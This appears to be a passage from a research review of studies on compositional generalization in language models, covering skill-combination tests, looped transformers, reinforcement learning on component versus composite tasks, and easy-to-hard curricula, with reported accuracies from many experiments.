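| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini (reasoning model) | 18% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but the improvement levelled off, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama did no better than the 70-billion one. The two reasoning models, which could write up to 2,000 tokens of working before answering, did better than ordinary models of the same generation. It is hard to tell how much of o4-mini's advantage comes from the working, because OpenAI does not disclose how the two models differ. The estimate of GPT-6 Astra's time horizon without a chain of thought suggests that more recent models can also do much more without written steps, but it doesn't separate better composition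 from better knowledge of the parts.

Khandelwal and Pavlick then looked for the intermediate answer inside a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They used the logit lens, which converts the model's internal state after each layer into the tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. When the model had to give a word's opposite in Spanish, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers, before the Spanish word. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, it produced correct years, but the logit lens showed no sign of the director's name.

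The model therefore seems to compose on some tasks and go straight to the answer on others, and 82% of examples clearly showed one process or the other. The strength of the intermediate answer's signal correlated only weakly with accuracy on a task (r² = 0.22). The director's name could still be present in a form that the logit lens can't detect. But if the finding is right, we can't tell from a correct answer which process produced it.

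### Combinations too numerous to have been seen

Outsiders can't keep particular skill combinations out of a commercial chatbot's training data. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) instead draws from so many possible combinations that the training text was unlikely to contain most of them. The test, which grew out of Arora and Goyal's theory, picks k skills at random from a list and requires the model to write a text that uses all of them.

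An example with invented numbers shows how the counting argument works. A list of 100 skills gives 4,950 pairs, all of which a large body of text could easily contain, but about 75 million groups of five. Suppose the training text includes 10 million passages that each use exactly five of the skills. Even if every passage used a different five, they would cover only 13% of the groups. A model that succeeded on 30% of randomly chosen groups would therefore have to succeed on some that were absent from its training text.

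The Skill-Mix paper concludes from calculations of this kind that GPT-4's reasonable performance with five skills suggests it was going beyond "stochastic parrot" behaviour, or stitching together text from its training data. That would not mean GPT-4 could do everything that composition requires. A new group of five skills may contain pairs and triples that the model has often seen. The skills also need not depend on one another, whereas steps in long multiplication use the results of earlier ones. GPT-4 could therefore do well on Skill-Mix and still fail at long multiplication.

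*Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) tests whether practice at combining a few skills helps models combine more. The researchers collected texts that had earned full marks on Skill-Mix with one, two or three skills, fine-tuned models on them, and tested the models on groups of up to five. They also divided the skills by category and left half out of fine-tuning, to see whether models could combine skills they had not practised combining. According to the summary in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, small models learned to combine skills this way, and the ability generalized. However, the withheld skills had probably appeared in the models' pretraining data. Fine-tuning may have taught a general habit of fitting several skills into one text.

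### Skills shown only in the prompt

A harder test introduces the skills in the prompt. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, * before two words means the model should replace each with its opposite, and # after them means it should swap their order, so the right answer to "* Rich Humble #" is "Proud Poor". The prompt contains examples of each operation alone and of both together.

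Adding examples of the combined task improved accuracy, but adding examples of the single operations usually reduced it. Llama-13B's average accuracy dropped by 7.5% when the number of examples for each operation rose from 2 to 30. The models often performed just one of the two operations, and they did so more often when the prompt contained more examples of that operation. They seem to have treated the prompt as a set of separate tasks and matched the question to one of them.

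They appear to have relied mainly on the symbols to do this. When the researchers used different symbols in the combined examples and the question, adding examples of single operations had little effect. Writing out the intermediate result in the combined examples did not reliably help either, because a model could still match a single operation to the wrong step. Accuracy improved when the researchers rewrote each single-operation example as a combined one with a placeholder for the missing step. Most of the 12 models date from 2023, so newer models may be better at recognising the structure unaided.

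### What training has to cover

Whether a test combination counts as new depends on whether one compares its steps or its effect with those seen in training. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026), small transformers learned to apply sequences of simple functions to strings of letters. One function returns the most common letter in a string, and another sorts the letters alphabetically. Sorting a string doesn't change its most common letter, and sorting a single letter does nothing, so the two functions give the same result in either order. A model trained on one order can therefore get the other right without composing the functions.

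To remove such overlaps, the researchers used six random lookup tables, each of which replaces every letter with another. Almost any two sequences of these tables have different effects. Models that gave only the final string scored exactly 0% on new sequences, even those with just two tables. Models trained to write out each intermediate string remained almost perfect on new sequences of the same length.

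Overlap between training and test sequences also raised scores when it held for only some inputs. In one experiment, Pruthi and colleagues divided sequences of six ordinary string functions so that no test sequence was equivalent to a training sequence. Models that gave only the final answer scored 84% when two sequences counted as equivalent only if their outputs matched on at least 95% of inputs, but 4% when a match on 1% was enough. The 1% threshold also makes the test sequences less like the training ones in general, so the lookup tables provide cleaner evidence.

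The second condition is module coverage, which means that each function should appear in training in the same positions and next to the same neighbours as in the test. Accuracy fell steadily as the training and test sets diverged in this respect, including for models that wrote out their steps. Those models also did well only on sequences close in length to the ones in training, which resembles the failure on long SCAN commands.

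Redhardt, Akram and Schug argue in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) that enough scale can produce the ability to combine skills in new ways. Pruthi and colleagues group that work with research in which success requires training on every module in sufficiently diverse combinations. If that grouping is right, scale may help a model extract a general method from varied examples, but it would not make up for missing examples.

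Pruthi and colleagues found a similar effect in a pretrained model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning data included other programs that did the same job as the test programs, and only slightly when it did not. This held even after they replaced the functions' names with random strings. But they could not control the programs' length or structure as they could with the artificial functions, so they don't claim that this equivalence accounts for the whole gain.

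### Facts that follow from other facts

Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, asked how far models can extend a rule that they must first discover. They built artificial worlds of 1,024 places connected by actions. In one kind of world, going forward and then right always leads to the same place as going right and then forward. For example, if forward from place 1 leads to place 0, right from 0 leads to 2, and right from 1 leads to 3, then forward from 3 must lead to 2, a move the model never sees in training.

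The proof depth of an unseen move is the number of rounds of inference needed to work it out. A move of depth one follows directly from moves in training, while a move of depth two also depends on a move that one must infer first. The researchers trained transformers on paths of two moves, giving them the starting place and the actions but not the place in between. These were the results on unseen moves:

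| Proof depth | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 4 | 5% |

At greater depths, accuracy was no better than chance. Longer training paths improved accuracy, and with paths of four moves, models reached 95% at depth two and levelled off at around 20% at greater depths. Models learned the moves in order of depth. Only 3% of their correct inferences came before they had inferred the other unseen moves that those inferences depended on, compared with the 11% expected if correct answers at the same depth were unrelated to one another. This suggests that the models built some inferences on others, although slowly and with many errors.

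Detkov and Thomson's models did no better than chance at any depth when the training input included the place in between. Pruthi and colleagues found that intermediate results help, but their experiment tested a different ability. Their step-by-step models could write out each intermediate string during the test and apply a function they already knew to it, while Detkov and Thomson's models had to infer an unknown move in one go. If a model always sees the place in between during training, it can learn each move as a separate fact without finding the rule that connects them.

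Detkov and Thomson found a similar effect of wording in pretrained language models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on family relationships, then asked for grandparents that the training sentences had not described as grandparents. Models trained on sentences like "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" reached 73% accuracy, while those trained on sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" scored close to chance. Part of this gain comes from a shortcut, because the first sentence already links Dana to Vera. In a small transformer trained on a comparable artificial task, removing such shortcuts cut accuracy from 92% to 50%.

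### Fixed depth and looped networks

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out before producing the next token. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy et al., 2026) describes a further obstacle, which can arise with only two steps. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model retrieves John Lennon in its early layers and then has to retrieve Yoko Ono in later ones. If the model stores the fact about Lennon's spouse only in its early layers, it can't use that fact for the second step. It can therefore store both facts and still fail to combine them, which would produce a compositionality gap.

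A chain of thought avoids this by putting "John Lennon" back into the input, so the second step starts again from the first layer. A looped, or recurrent-depth, transformer does something similar internally. It runs the same layers several times, feeding each pass's output into the next, so every fact stored in those layers is available on every pass.

Kohli and colleagues tested this with 40,000 artificial facts. They trained networks on every fact individually but left 5% of the facts out of the two-step training questions, then tested the networks on questions that combined two of the left-out facts. An ordinary eight-layer network never learned to answer these questions, however long it trained. A four-layer network that applied its layers twice, and so used the same amount of computation, did learn to answer them. It did so long after it had memorised the training questions, and only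 once it could answer new questions that combined the other facts.

Looping also helps with longer chains, because developers can increase the number of passes after training. Networks trained with eight passes on chains of up to 12 facts could follow chains of up to 19 when they ran for more passes. Too many passes lowered the networks' confidence in the right answer, a problem known as overthinking, which limited the length of the chains they could follow.

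Looped networks do not always have an advantage, though. Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, trained small networks to tell whether a path connects two points in a graph, using paths of up to five links. In the looped network, each pass can carry information across only one link. With enough passes, it answered every question correctly for paths of up to eight links but dropped to chance at ten. An ordinary transformer scored 77% at six links and fell to chance by eight. But on nested true-or-false expressions and on family relationships described in text, ordinary transformers with about four to six times as many parameters did as well or up to two points better.

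Chen also tried training the looped network to give the right answer after every pass, instead of only after the last. A wider version of the network solved 84% of ten-link questions with the original method, but its accuracy fell to chance with this one. The network had learned to guess early, answering 65% of twelve-link questions correctly after a single pass, before any information could have travelled between the two points. It may have been using clues such as the number of links in the graph.

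## Does practice on the parts teach the whole?

A developer who wants a model to fix software bugs could train it on whole repairs, or on separate skills such as finding the faulty function and editing it. Short exercises on separate skills are often easier to write and check, but they help with whole repairs only if the model can then combine the skills. Models often fail at combinations that their training examples did not cover. Several recent experiments test whether models combine skills better after reinforcement learning, which rewards any method that reaches the right answer.

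### Tasks as graphs of skills

He and colleagues describe a task as a dependency graph. Each point is one use of a skill, and an arrow shows that one use needs the result of another. One of their examples is building a binary search tree, which stores smaller values to the left of each entry and larger ones to the right. The model starts with an empty tree and must insert 5, insert 2, insert 8, delete 2 and insert 3. It puts 5 at the top, 2 to its left and 8 to its right. Then it removes 2 and puts 3 in the empty place. Each operation changes the tree left by the previous one, so the graph is a line of five points.

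The simplest graphs repeat one skill, such as insertion. Harder ones mix several skills in a chain, like the insertions and deletions above. The hardest graphs branch and merge. To build a segment tree, for example, a model keeps splitting a list of numbers in half, summarises each piece, and merges the summaries of neighbouring pieces. It can summarise each half independently, but it needs both summaries to merge them, so it has to go back to a result it may have worked out much earlier.

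### Single operations and whole sequences

He and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-4B, an open model, on single operations and another on sequences of operations, each for 30 steps. The sequences covered five data structures, including arrays and search trees. In training, each structure began with 5 to 10 entries and each sequence had 5 to 10 operations, while the tests went up to 30.

Training on single operations made the model better at them but barely helped with sequences. The version trained on sequences became much better at sequences and was about as good at single operations as the version trained only on those. When the sequences mixed insertions with deletions, the version trained on single operations did little or no better than the original model. OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern on these mixed sequences.

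The gap was widest on segment trees. Every version was nearly perfect at the separate skills, but the one trained only on those skills soon fell to almost zero on the whole task as the lists grew. The version trained on whole trees did much better, though its accuracy also dropped steeply. Besides branching, the length of the answer may have contributed to the drop. The answer must list six numbers for every node of the tree, which means 114 numbers for a list of 10 and 354 for a list of 30, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong.

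A sequence of ten operations also uses the skills ten times as often as a single operation, so the same number of training steps gives more practice when the model trains on sequences. This may help explain why the model stayed so strong on single operations after training on sequences. It is less likely to explain the failures on segment trees, where the model had almost nothing left to learn about the parts.

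*OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar result in mathematics. Reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on separate skills above 69%, but the models almost always failed on problems that needed two of those skills together.

He and colleagues also ran a small test with tool use, in which the model must write the function calls a request needs. Training on requests that needed one call did not carry over well to requests that needed several. But the calls were parallel, such as looking up the weather in several cities, and none used another's result. The test may therefore show only that a model trained to write one call tends to stop after one.

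### Small errors and unfamiliar states

He and colleagues give two reasons why practice on parts falls short. Errors accumulate over a long solution, and the solution passes through states that the model rarely met while practising single operations. They combine these in one bound:

chance of failure ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the model's average error rate on the single operations it practised. The coverage factor C is large when a state that comes up in full solutions is rare in the practice. C is at least the number of steps, as long as the model has some chance of reaching every step without a mistake.

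With 20 steps, a 1% error rate and practice that matches the full solutions exactly, C is 20 and the bound is 20%. If one state is five times rarer in practice than in the solutions, C rises to 100 and the bound to 100%, which no longer rules out failure every time. He and colleagues prove that this can happen. Suppose a model must insert the numbers 1 to 20 in order, and it handles the first 19 correctly but always gets the last one wrong. Its average error on single insertions is only 5%, yet it fails every full sequence.

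Branching tasks require decisions that single operations don't. When several pieces of a segment tree are ready, the model has to choose which to work on next. Accuracy on the separate skills, even if perfect, doesn't measure how well the model makes that choice.

Transfer from the whole to the parts is easier to explain. The first step of a sequence is a single operation, so if a mistake there always ruins the answer, a model that solves 90% of sequences must get at least 90% of first steps right. This guarantee is weak when the model solves few sequences, and it applies to other single operations only if they resemble those first steps.

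The experiments don't show how much each cause contributes. A difference in success rate too small to notice on single operations can become large over 30 steps. Checking the intermediate states would show where the errors begin, but the model's final accuracy fell when He and colleagues required it to write those states out in a fixed format.

### From pairs of functions to longer chains

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, concluded, more optimistically, that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They used 25 functions that change a string, with uninformative names such as func_16. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, and another puts brackets around every letter. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each function, then had different versions practise single functions, pairs, or a mixture. They tested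 these versions on functions that had not appeared in any training pair.

The version that practised single functions got about 90% of them right, but under 25% of pairs and almost none of the longer chains. If the only difficulty were getting both functions right, it would have solved about 81% of pairs. Training on pairs raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on chains of three functions, and from 1% to 15% on chains of four.

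So the two studies are consistent. Both found that practice on parts did little for composites, but that practice on short composites helped with longer ones. The optimistic result depends on including pairs in the training.

The mistakes suggest a cause other than the two that He and colleagues propose. On chains of three functions, the version trained on single functions ignored the composition entirely in over half of its answers, for example by applying only one function. It may have learned to do this from fine-tuning on about 116,000 examples with one function each. After training on pairs, this kind of mistake disappeared, and the most common mistake became an error within a single function.

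The ability to combine string functions also carried over to Countdown, a task in which a model has to reach a target number by arithmetic on a given set of numbers. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the basics of Countdown, and it solved about 17% of puzzles with three numbers. Further training on single string functions raised this to about 20%, while training on both single functions and pairs raised it to 35%. A model trained on the pairs but not on the basics of Countdown failed completely.

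*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) also supports teaching the parts first. It compares fine-tuning on separate skills with fine-tuning on composites as preparation for reinforcement learning on composites. Fine-tuning on composites worked slightly better on questions with two or three steps. On questions with five steps, fine-tuning on the separate skills gave 67% accuracy, compared with 47% for fine-tuning on composites. But accuracy after fine-tuning on the separate skills rose between three and five steps, which suggests that the estimates for longer questions are noisy.

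Studies disagree about whether a model needs composite examples before reinforcement learning begins. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models worked on chains of algebra problems. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems greatly improved performance when fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those examples it did not help, even though the model could solve the individual problems. Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, needed no composite examples in fine-tuning.

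The length of the first chains may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each problem. The chance that at least one is correct is 81% if the model's success rate is 10%, but less than 2% if it is 0.1%, which leaves training almost no correct answers to reinforce. The model may have solved pairs occasionally but chains of three to five too rarely to learn from them. Neither experiment tests this directly.

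### The shape of a problem

Structure, as well as the number of steps, can make a composite hard. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) uses Countdown to compare solutions that have the same number of operations but different structures. For example, (A − B) × (C − D) is balanced, because each side of the multiplication uses two numbers. A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) is right-heavy, because the first division has one number on its left and three on its right.

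They trained Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning on puzzles with three or four numbers. They chose the structures first and then the numbers, because the usual way of generating puzzles produces far more simple sums than nested divisions. For solutions whose final operation is subtraction or division, the table shows how often the models' answers using each structure were correct.

| Final operation and structure | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
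|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, balanced | 92% | 90% |
| Subtraction, left-heavy | 81% | 84% |
| Subtraction, right-heavy | 73% | 86% |
| Division, balanced | 88% | 91% |
| Division, left-heavy | 77% | 83% |
| Division, right-heavy | 61% | 80% |

Balanced solutions have a composition depth of two and the others a depth of three, so the advantage of balanced solutions may come from their lower depth. Left-heavy and right-heavy solutions have the same depth, so depth can't explain the difference between them. Park and colleagues attribute that difference to the need to look ahead. To write A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), the model has to start dividing A by something before it has written the harder part. The gap is much smaller in the larger model, and reversed for subtraction, so larger models may mostly overcome this weakness.

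These results also qualify He and colleagues' finding that branching tasks are the hardest. A balanced Countdown solution branches and merges, yet the models handled it best. Branching may be hard mainly when the model must keep track of many results, as in a large segment tree.

In another experiment, Park and colleagues removed every puzzle built on A ÷ B + C from the training set. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use this structure, first in puzzles with three numbers and then in larger ones. It had practised division and addition in other combinations, so it was combining known operations in a way it had not practised. But it was still trained on composite puzzles, which fits the results from string functions.

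### Making composite training data

If models need practice on composite problems, developers need a supply of them. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, build them from existing mathematics problems, partly because models exhaust the originals. The usual algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for that problem, so a model learns nothing from a problem it always solves. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 12,000 problems, the share it solved on every attempt passed 50% within 50 steps and settled at around 75%.

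The method links two problems by a number. In one example, the answer to the first problem is 7 and the second problem contains the number 1. The combined problem calls the first answer X, replaces the 1 with Y, and states that Y is 6 less than X. The model has to solve the first problem to get the second right. For one small model, linking problems this way cut the share of problems it solved every time from 81.5% to 41.4%.

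With training sets of equal size, combined problems raised the average score on six tests from 28.1% to 30.3% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.5% to 40.9% for a 14-billion-parameter model. Adding chains of three problems later in training raised the smaller model's score to 36.4%. A 30-billion-parameter model gained 11.5 points, but it scored only 29.2% after ordinary training, well below the 14-billion-parameter model, so its low baseline may account for much of the gain.

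The tests were mostly ordinary competition and exam questions, so the gains don't show that the models got better at combining skills. The harder problems may simply have given the models more to learn from. Xu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on ordinary problems raised a small model's score by 2.3 points on such problems and 6.6 on combined ones. This resembles the transfer from parts to whole that He and colleagues rarely saw, except that a competition problem already takes several steps, so practising it is unlike practising a single insertion.

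Linking problems at random can combine skills that don't belong together. In *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) label existing instructions with the skills they need and group skills that often occur together. They then choose combinations that are varied but make sense, and have a language model write instructions that require them. Fine-tuning on 4,000 of these examples raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on WildBench, a test of complex instructions, from 34.2 to 36.3. Fine-tuning on random combinations lowered it to 30.8.

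The researchers also report that adding 500 two-skill examples to 4,000 single-skill ones raised a WildBench score from −22.75 to 23.91. The gain might come from practice on combined skills, but the quality of the examples could matter too. Another model's score fell from 45.4 to −11.4 after fine-tuning on an older collection of simple instructions. A language model grades the answers on this test, so a change in how a model writes can greatly change its score.

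### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether these gains are new abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. They compared models before and after training on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

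For example, suppose that a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and that training changes these rates to 90% and zero. Its average accuracy on one attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

With so many attempts, some correct answers could be lucky guesses. To check, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school-level problems the models had solved. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. The same crossing also appeared on programming problems, where guessing an answer that passes every test is nearly impossible.

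Yuan and colleagues reply that such benchmarks leave little to learn, because the original model already solves most of the problems given enough attempts. They also saw the gap shrink with more attempts on single functions and pairs, but it widened on longer chains. For chains of five, the model that had practised pairs led by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves in practice, but weaker evidence that the model lacked the ability before. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts has a pass@1,024 of only about 1%, which is hard to distinguish from zero. The comparison model had also just been fine-tuned on single functions, which may have suppressed some of its ability to follow nested ones.

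The Countdown experiment suggests an intermediate answer. Before training, the model could already write expressions of the form A ÷ B + C, but it had little or no ability to tell when to use them. Even with many more attempts, it very rarely used them on the puzzles they would solve. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* similarly finds that models learn weak procedures in pretraining and that reinforcement learning turns these into reliable strategies. In those experiments, having met the separate skills in pretraining was not enough; the model also needed to have learned some way of organising them.

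Other replies to Yue and colleagues are less decisive. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning, kept their advantage over their base versions as k grew. But it tested only up to k = 16, and the crossings Yue and colleagues found often came at much larger k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains at both k = 1 and k = 256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Its method first finds problems near the limit of what the model can solve, then adds guidance from a teacher before reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model's solutions can widen the range of problems a model solves, so the teacher's guidance may explain the gain at k = 256.

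## Does training on easier problems carry over to harder ones?

Developers often have many easy problems with reliable answers but few hard ones, because fewer people can solve hard problems and even experts make more mistakes on them. So they want training on easy problems to improve a model's performance on hard ones, which researchers call easy-to-hard generalization. Some developers also use a curriculum, which orders the training problems from easy to hard, because they expect it to work better than a random order.

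Whether training on easy problems helps with hard ones is a separate question from whether the order of training matters. A model might learn something useful for hard problems from easy ones even if it makes no difference when it sees them. A curriculum that moves from easy to hard might also work only because it ends with hard problems, in which case training on the easy ones alone would not be enough.

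### What makes a problem hard

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured difficulty in seven ways. Six reflect human ideas of difficulty: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, the length of the question, the length of the answer and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is how hard the answer was for other models to learn. Models did worse on harder questions by every measure, but the measures agreed only weakly with one another.

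Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty without human judgement. They fitted a Rasch model to public results from more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks, so a question counts as hard if only the strongest models tend to get it right. This difficulty did not correlate consistently with the human measures. Its rank correlation with the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 on the GSM8K word problems but −0.08 on the MATH competition problems. Its rank correlation with answer length was 0.56 on MATH but −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

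How an experiment measures difficulty affects what it can show. If many of the "hard" questions are easy for a model, training on easy questions may seem to carry over to hard ones when in fact the two sets are about equally difficult for that model.

### Training only on easy problems

Hase and colleagues compared how three versions of a model did on hard questions. One had no training examples, one trained on easy questions, and one trained on hard questions. They then calculated how much of the benefit of hard training the easy training gave:

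gap recovered = (easy-trained score − untrained score) / (hard-trained score − untrained score)

For example, if a model scores 40% on hard questions without training, 48% after training on easy questions and 50% after training on hard ones, easy training recovers 80% of the gap. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, it usually recovered between 70% and 100%. The comparisons included science questions from grades 3 to 5 with those from grade 8, high-school questions with college questions, and word problems of two or three steps with those of six to eleven. Easy training recovered less of the gap when the difference in difficulty was larger. On college questions, it recovered 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

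These experiments used very little training, either eight or ten solved examples in the prompt or fitting to 160 examples. Ten third-grade questions can't teach a model college physics, and Hase and colleagues conclude that the examples bring out knowledge the model already has. The ratio also doesn't show the size of the gain. If training on hard problems adds only two points, training on easy ones can recover the whole gap by adding two points.

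Easy data may still be better value. When the researchers assumed that a hard example costs twice as much as an easy one, spending the same budget on easy examples gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, fine-tuned a 34-billion-parameter model on MATH problems, which are rated from level 1 to level 5 in difficulty. The model scored 32.2% on a test of all five levels after fine-tuning on levels 1 to 3, and 35.4% after fine-tuning on every level. The difference looks small partly because nearly half of the test consists of levels 1 to 3. If the harder training problems helped only on levels 4 and 5, they raised the score on those levels by about 6 points.

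Sun and colleagues had more success with a reward model, a second network that scores solutions. They trained it to judge the steps in solutions to easy problems, then used it to score solutions to hard ones. They expected this to carry over better because judging a solution is easier than producing one. The 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% when they sampled 1,024 solutions to each problem and used the reward model's scores to help choose the answer.

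They also used the reward model to guide reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 34.0%, compared with at most 31.4% after fine-tuning on solutions from every level. This method needs human solutions only for easy problems, but the model still trains on hard ones, so the result does not show that easy problems alone are enough.

Kordi and colleagues divided each benchmark into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group and tested them on the other nine. They used seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The gains shrank as the difference in difficulty between the training and test groups grew, and some models ended up worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, training on the easiest group helped with the next few groups, but the benefit faded quickly in the harder half. Training on the hardest group of BBH, a set of difficult BIG-Bench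 tasks, made models worse at the easy questions.

Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier studies overestimated how far training carries over because they relied on human ratings and compared only two or three broad difficulty levels. Some of the disagreement may also come from the choice of models. Kordi and colleagues used models already trained to follow instructions, so a few more examples may have brought out little additional knowledge, whereas Hase and colleagues mainly used a base model. On GSM8K, Qwen models improved at many difficulty levels while Llama models mostly did not, even though the questions and their difficulty scores were the same.

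The ten groups are also small. Each GSM8K group has about 132 questions, so the score of a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The hardest groups probably also contain some questions with wrong official answers, since nearly every model would fail those. Such questions would make poor training data.

### Why the order could matter

One argument for training on easier problems first is that reinforcement learning teaches a model nothing from a problem when every sampled answer is wrong. If a model solves 20% of three-step problems but almost no six-step ones, nearly all the computation spent on the six-step problems is wasted until practice on the shorter ones raises the model's success rate on the longer ones. A random mixture also includes short problems from the start, so it can raise that success rate too, but it wastes more computation.

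A theoretical result about composition makes a stronger case for easy examples. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) analyses chains of k steps that rearrange N items. Each step applies one rearrangement given in the input and one hidden rearrangement that the model has to learn. The paper proves that if the training data show only the result of the whole chain, a learner with a practical amount of computation needs at least

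N^(c × k) examples

for some constant c, so the number grows exponentially with the length of the chain. The proof covers statistical-query learners, which learn from averages over many examples, much as gradient-based training does.

The paper's curriculum starts with single steps, then moves to chains of two, four, eight and so on. A model that can do chains of four can learn chains of eight by joining two of them, so reaching a chain of 64 takes seven stages. With this curriculum, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with N and k, and the number of layers grows with the logarithm of k. But the lower bound is for training on full chains alone, so the comparison shows that including shorter chains helps, but not that they have to come first.

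### Curricula compared with random mixtures

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, tested the effect of order directly by giving every schedule the same number of training updates. They used six models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters and three kinds of problem. Two were arithmetic word problems, with difficulty measured by the number of inference steps or premises. The third was knights and knaves, a puzzle in which the model has to work out which people always tell the truth and which always lie. Its difficulty was measured by the number of people.

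In one experiment, models practised on problems with one to five inference steps, and the tests went up to 18. These are the results for Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning:

| Inference steps | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 90% | 91% |
| 8 | 18% | 71% | 73% |
| 10 | 5% | 60% | 63% |
| 11 to 18 | 3% | 27% | 28% |

Training on easier problems clearly carried over to harder ones, but the order of the problems made almost no difference. Across the other models and tasks, no order, including hard to easy, was consistently better. The type of training mattered more. Reinforcement learning generally improved accuracy on problems harder than those in training, while fine-tuning on worked solutions sometimes lowered it below the original model's.

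The model could already solve 39% of the hardest training problems in this experiment, so a lack of rewards was not much of an obstacle. On the other kind of word problem, it initially solved only 4% of those with ten premises. Training in random order still raised this to 94%, the same as the curriculum, so training on a mixture can also get a model past a very low starting point.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, found a much larger advantage for a curriculum. They trained small transformers from scratch to continue number sequences. Under one rule, each number is the sum of the previous two, so 3 and 5 lead to 8. Other rules multiply the previous two numbers by fixed weights before adding them, and all sums wrap around to 0 after 126. The model has to infer from the sequence which rule applies. Difficulty here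 means the number of rules in the training data.

When the researchers trained on all the rules at once, models learned at most four, even with six layers, though another part of the paper says none learned four. The curriculum started with two rules and added another each time accuracy reached 95%, keeping the earlier ones in the training data. With it, two-layer models learned five rules and four-layer models learned ten, the largest number in the experiment. On a version with two rules and a tenth of the numbers hidden, models failed when trained on everything at once but succeeded when the researchers delayed either the second rule or the hiding of numbers.

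This training used correct next numbers instead of rewards, so a lack of rewards can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the rules interfere with one another. A model could learn one rule from 30% of its possible examples but failed when Chen and colleagues added 5% of another rule's examples. Adding more could help. One rule was too hard to learn from 30% of its own examples but became learnable when 50% of another rule's examples were added. Introducing rules one at a time may avoid the harmful stage. Mordig and colleagues' pretrained models may have faced less interference because they could already solve some problems of each kind and mostly had to learn to solve longer ones.

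Starting with easy problems can also have a cost. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on programming problems. They measured difficulty by how often another model, GPT-OSS 120B, solved each problem. In one comparison, they trained on 3,036 problems of a single level:

- **Easy problems** gave the fastest early gains, but the model seemed to overfit to simple tasks.
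- **Medium problems** did as well or better overall, and better on the medium and hard parts of the LiveCodeBench test.
- **Hard problems** gave slow progress because the model was rarely right and so seldom received a reward.

In a comparison of training orders, going from easy to hard problems gave fast progress but weaker results on harder tests. Starting with medium problems and moving to somewhat easier ones gave more balanced results. Starting with hard problems made the outcome depend more on the random seed, because early learning relied on a few lucky successes.

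Sancaktar and colleagues attribute this to a model's answers becoming less varied during reinforcement learning. If the model loses that variety while practising problems it can already solve, it is less likely to find solutions to hard ones later. However, they have not established that starting with medium problems and then changing the difficulty is better than training on medium problems throughout.

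The best difficulty level also depends on the model. Kordi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pikus and colleagues in which reinforcement learning worked best on the hardest examples. These findings may be compatible, because the hardest problems in a collection can still provide regular rewards if the model solves them once in ten tries, but provide almost none if it solves them once in 10,000.

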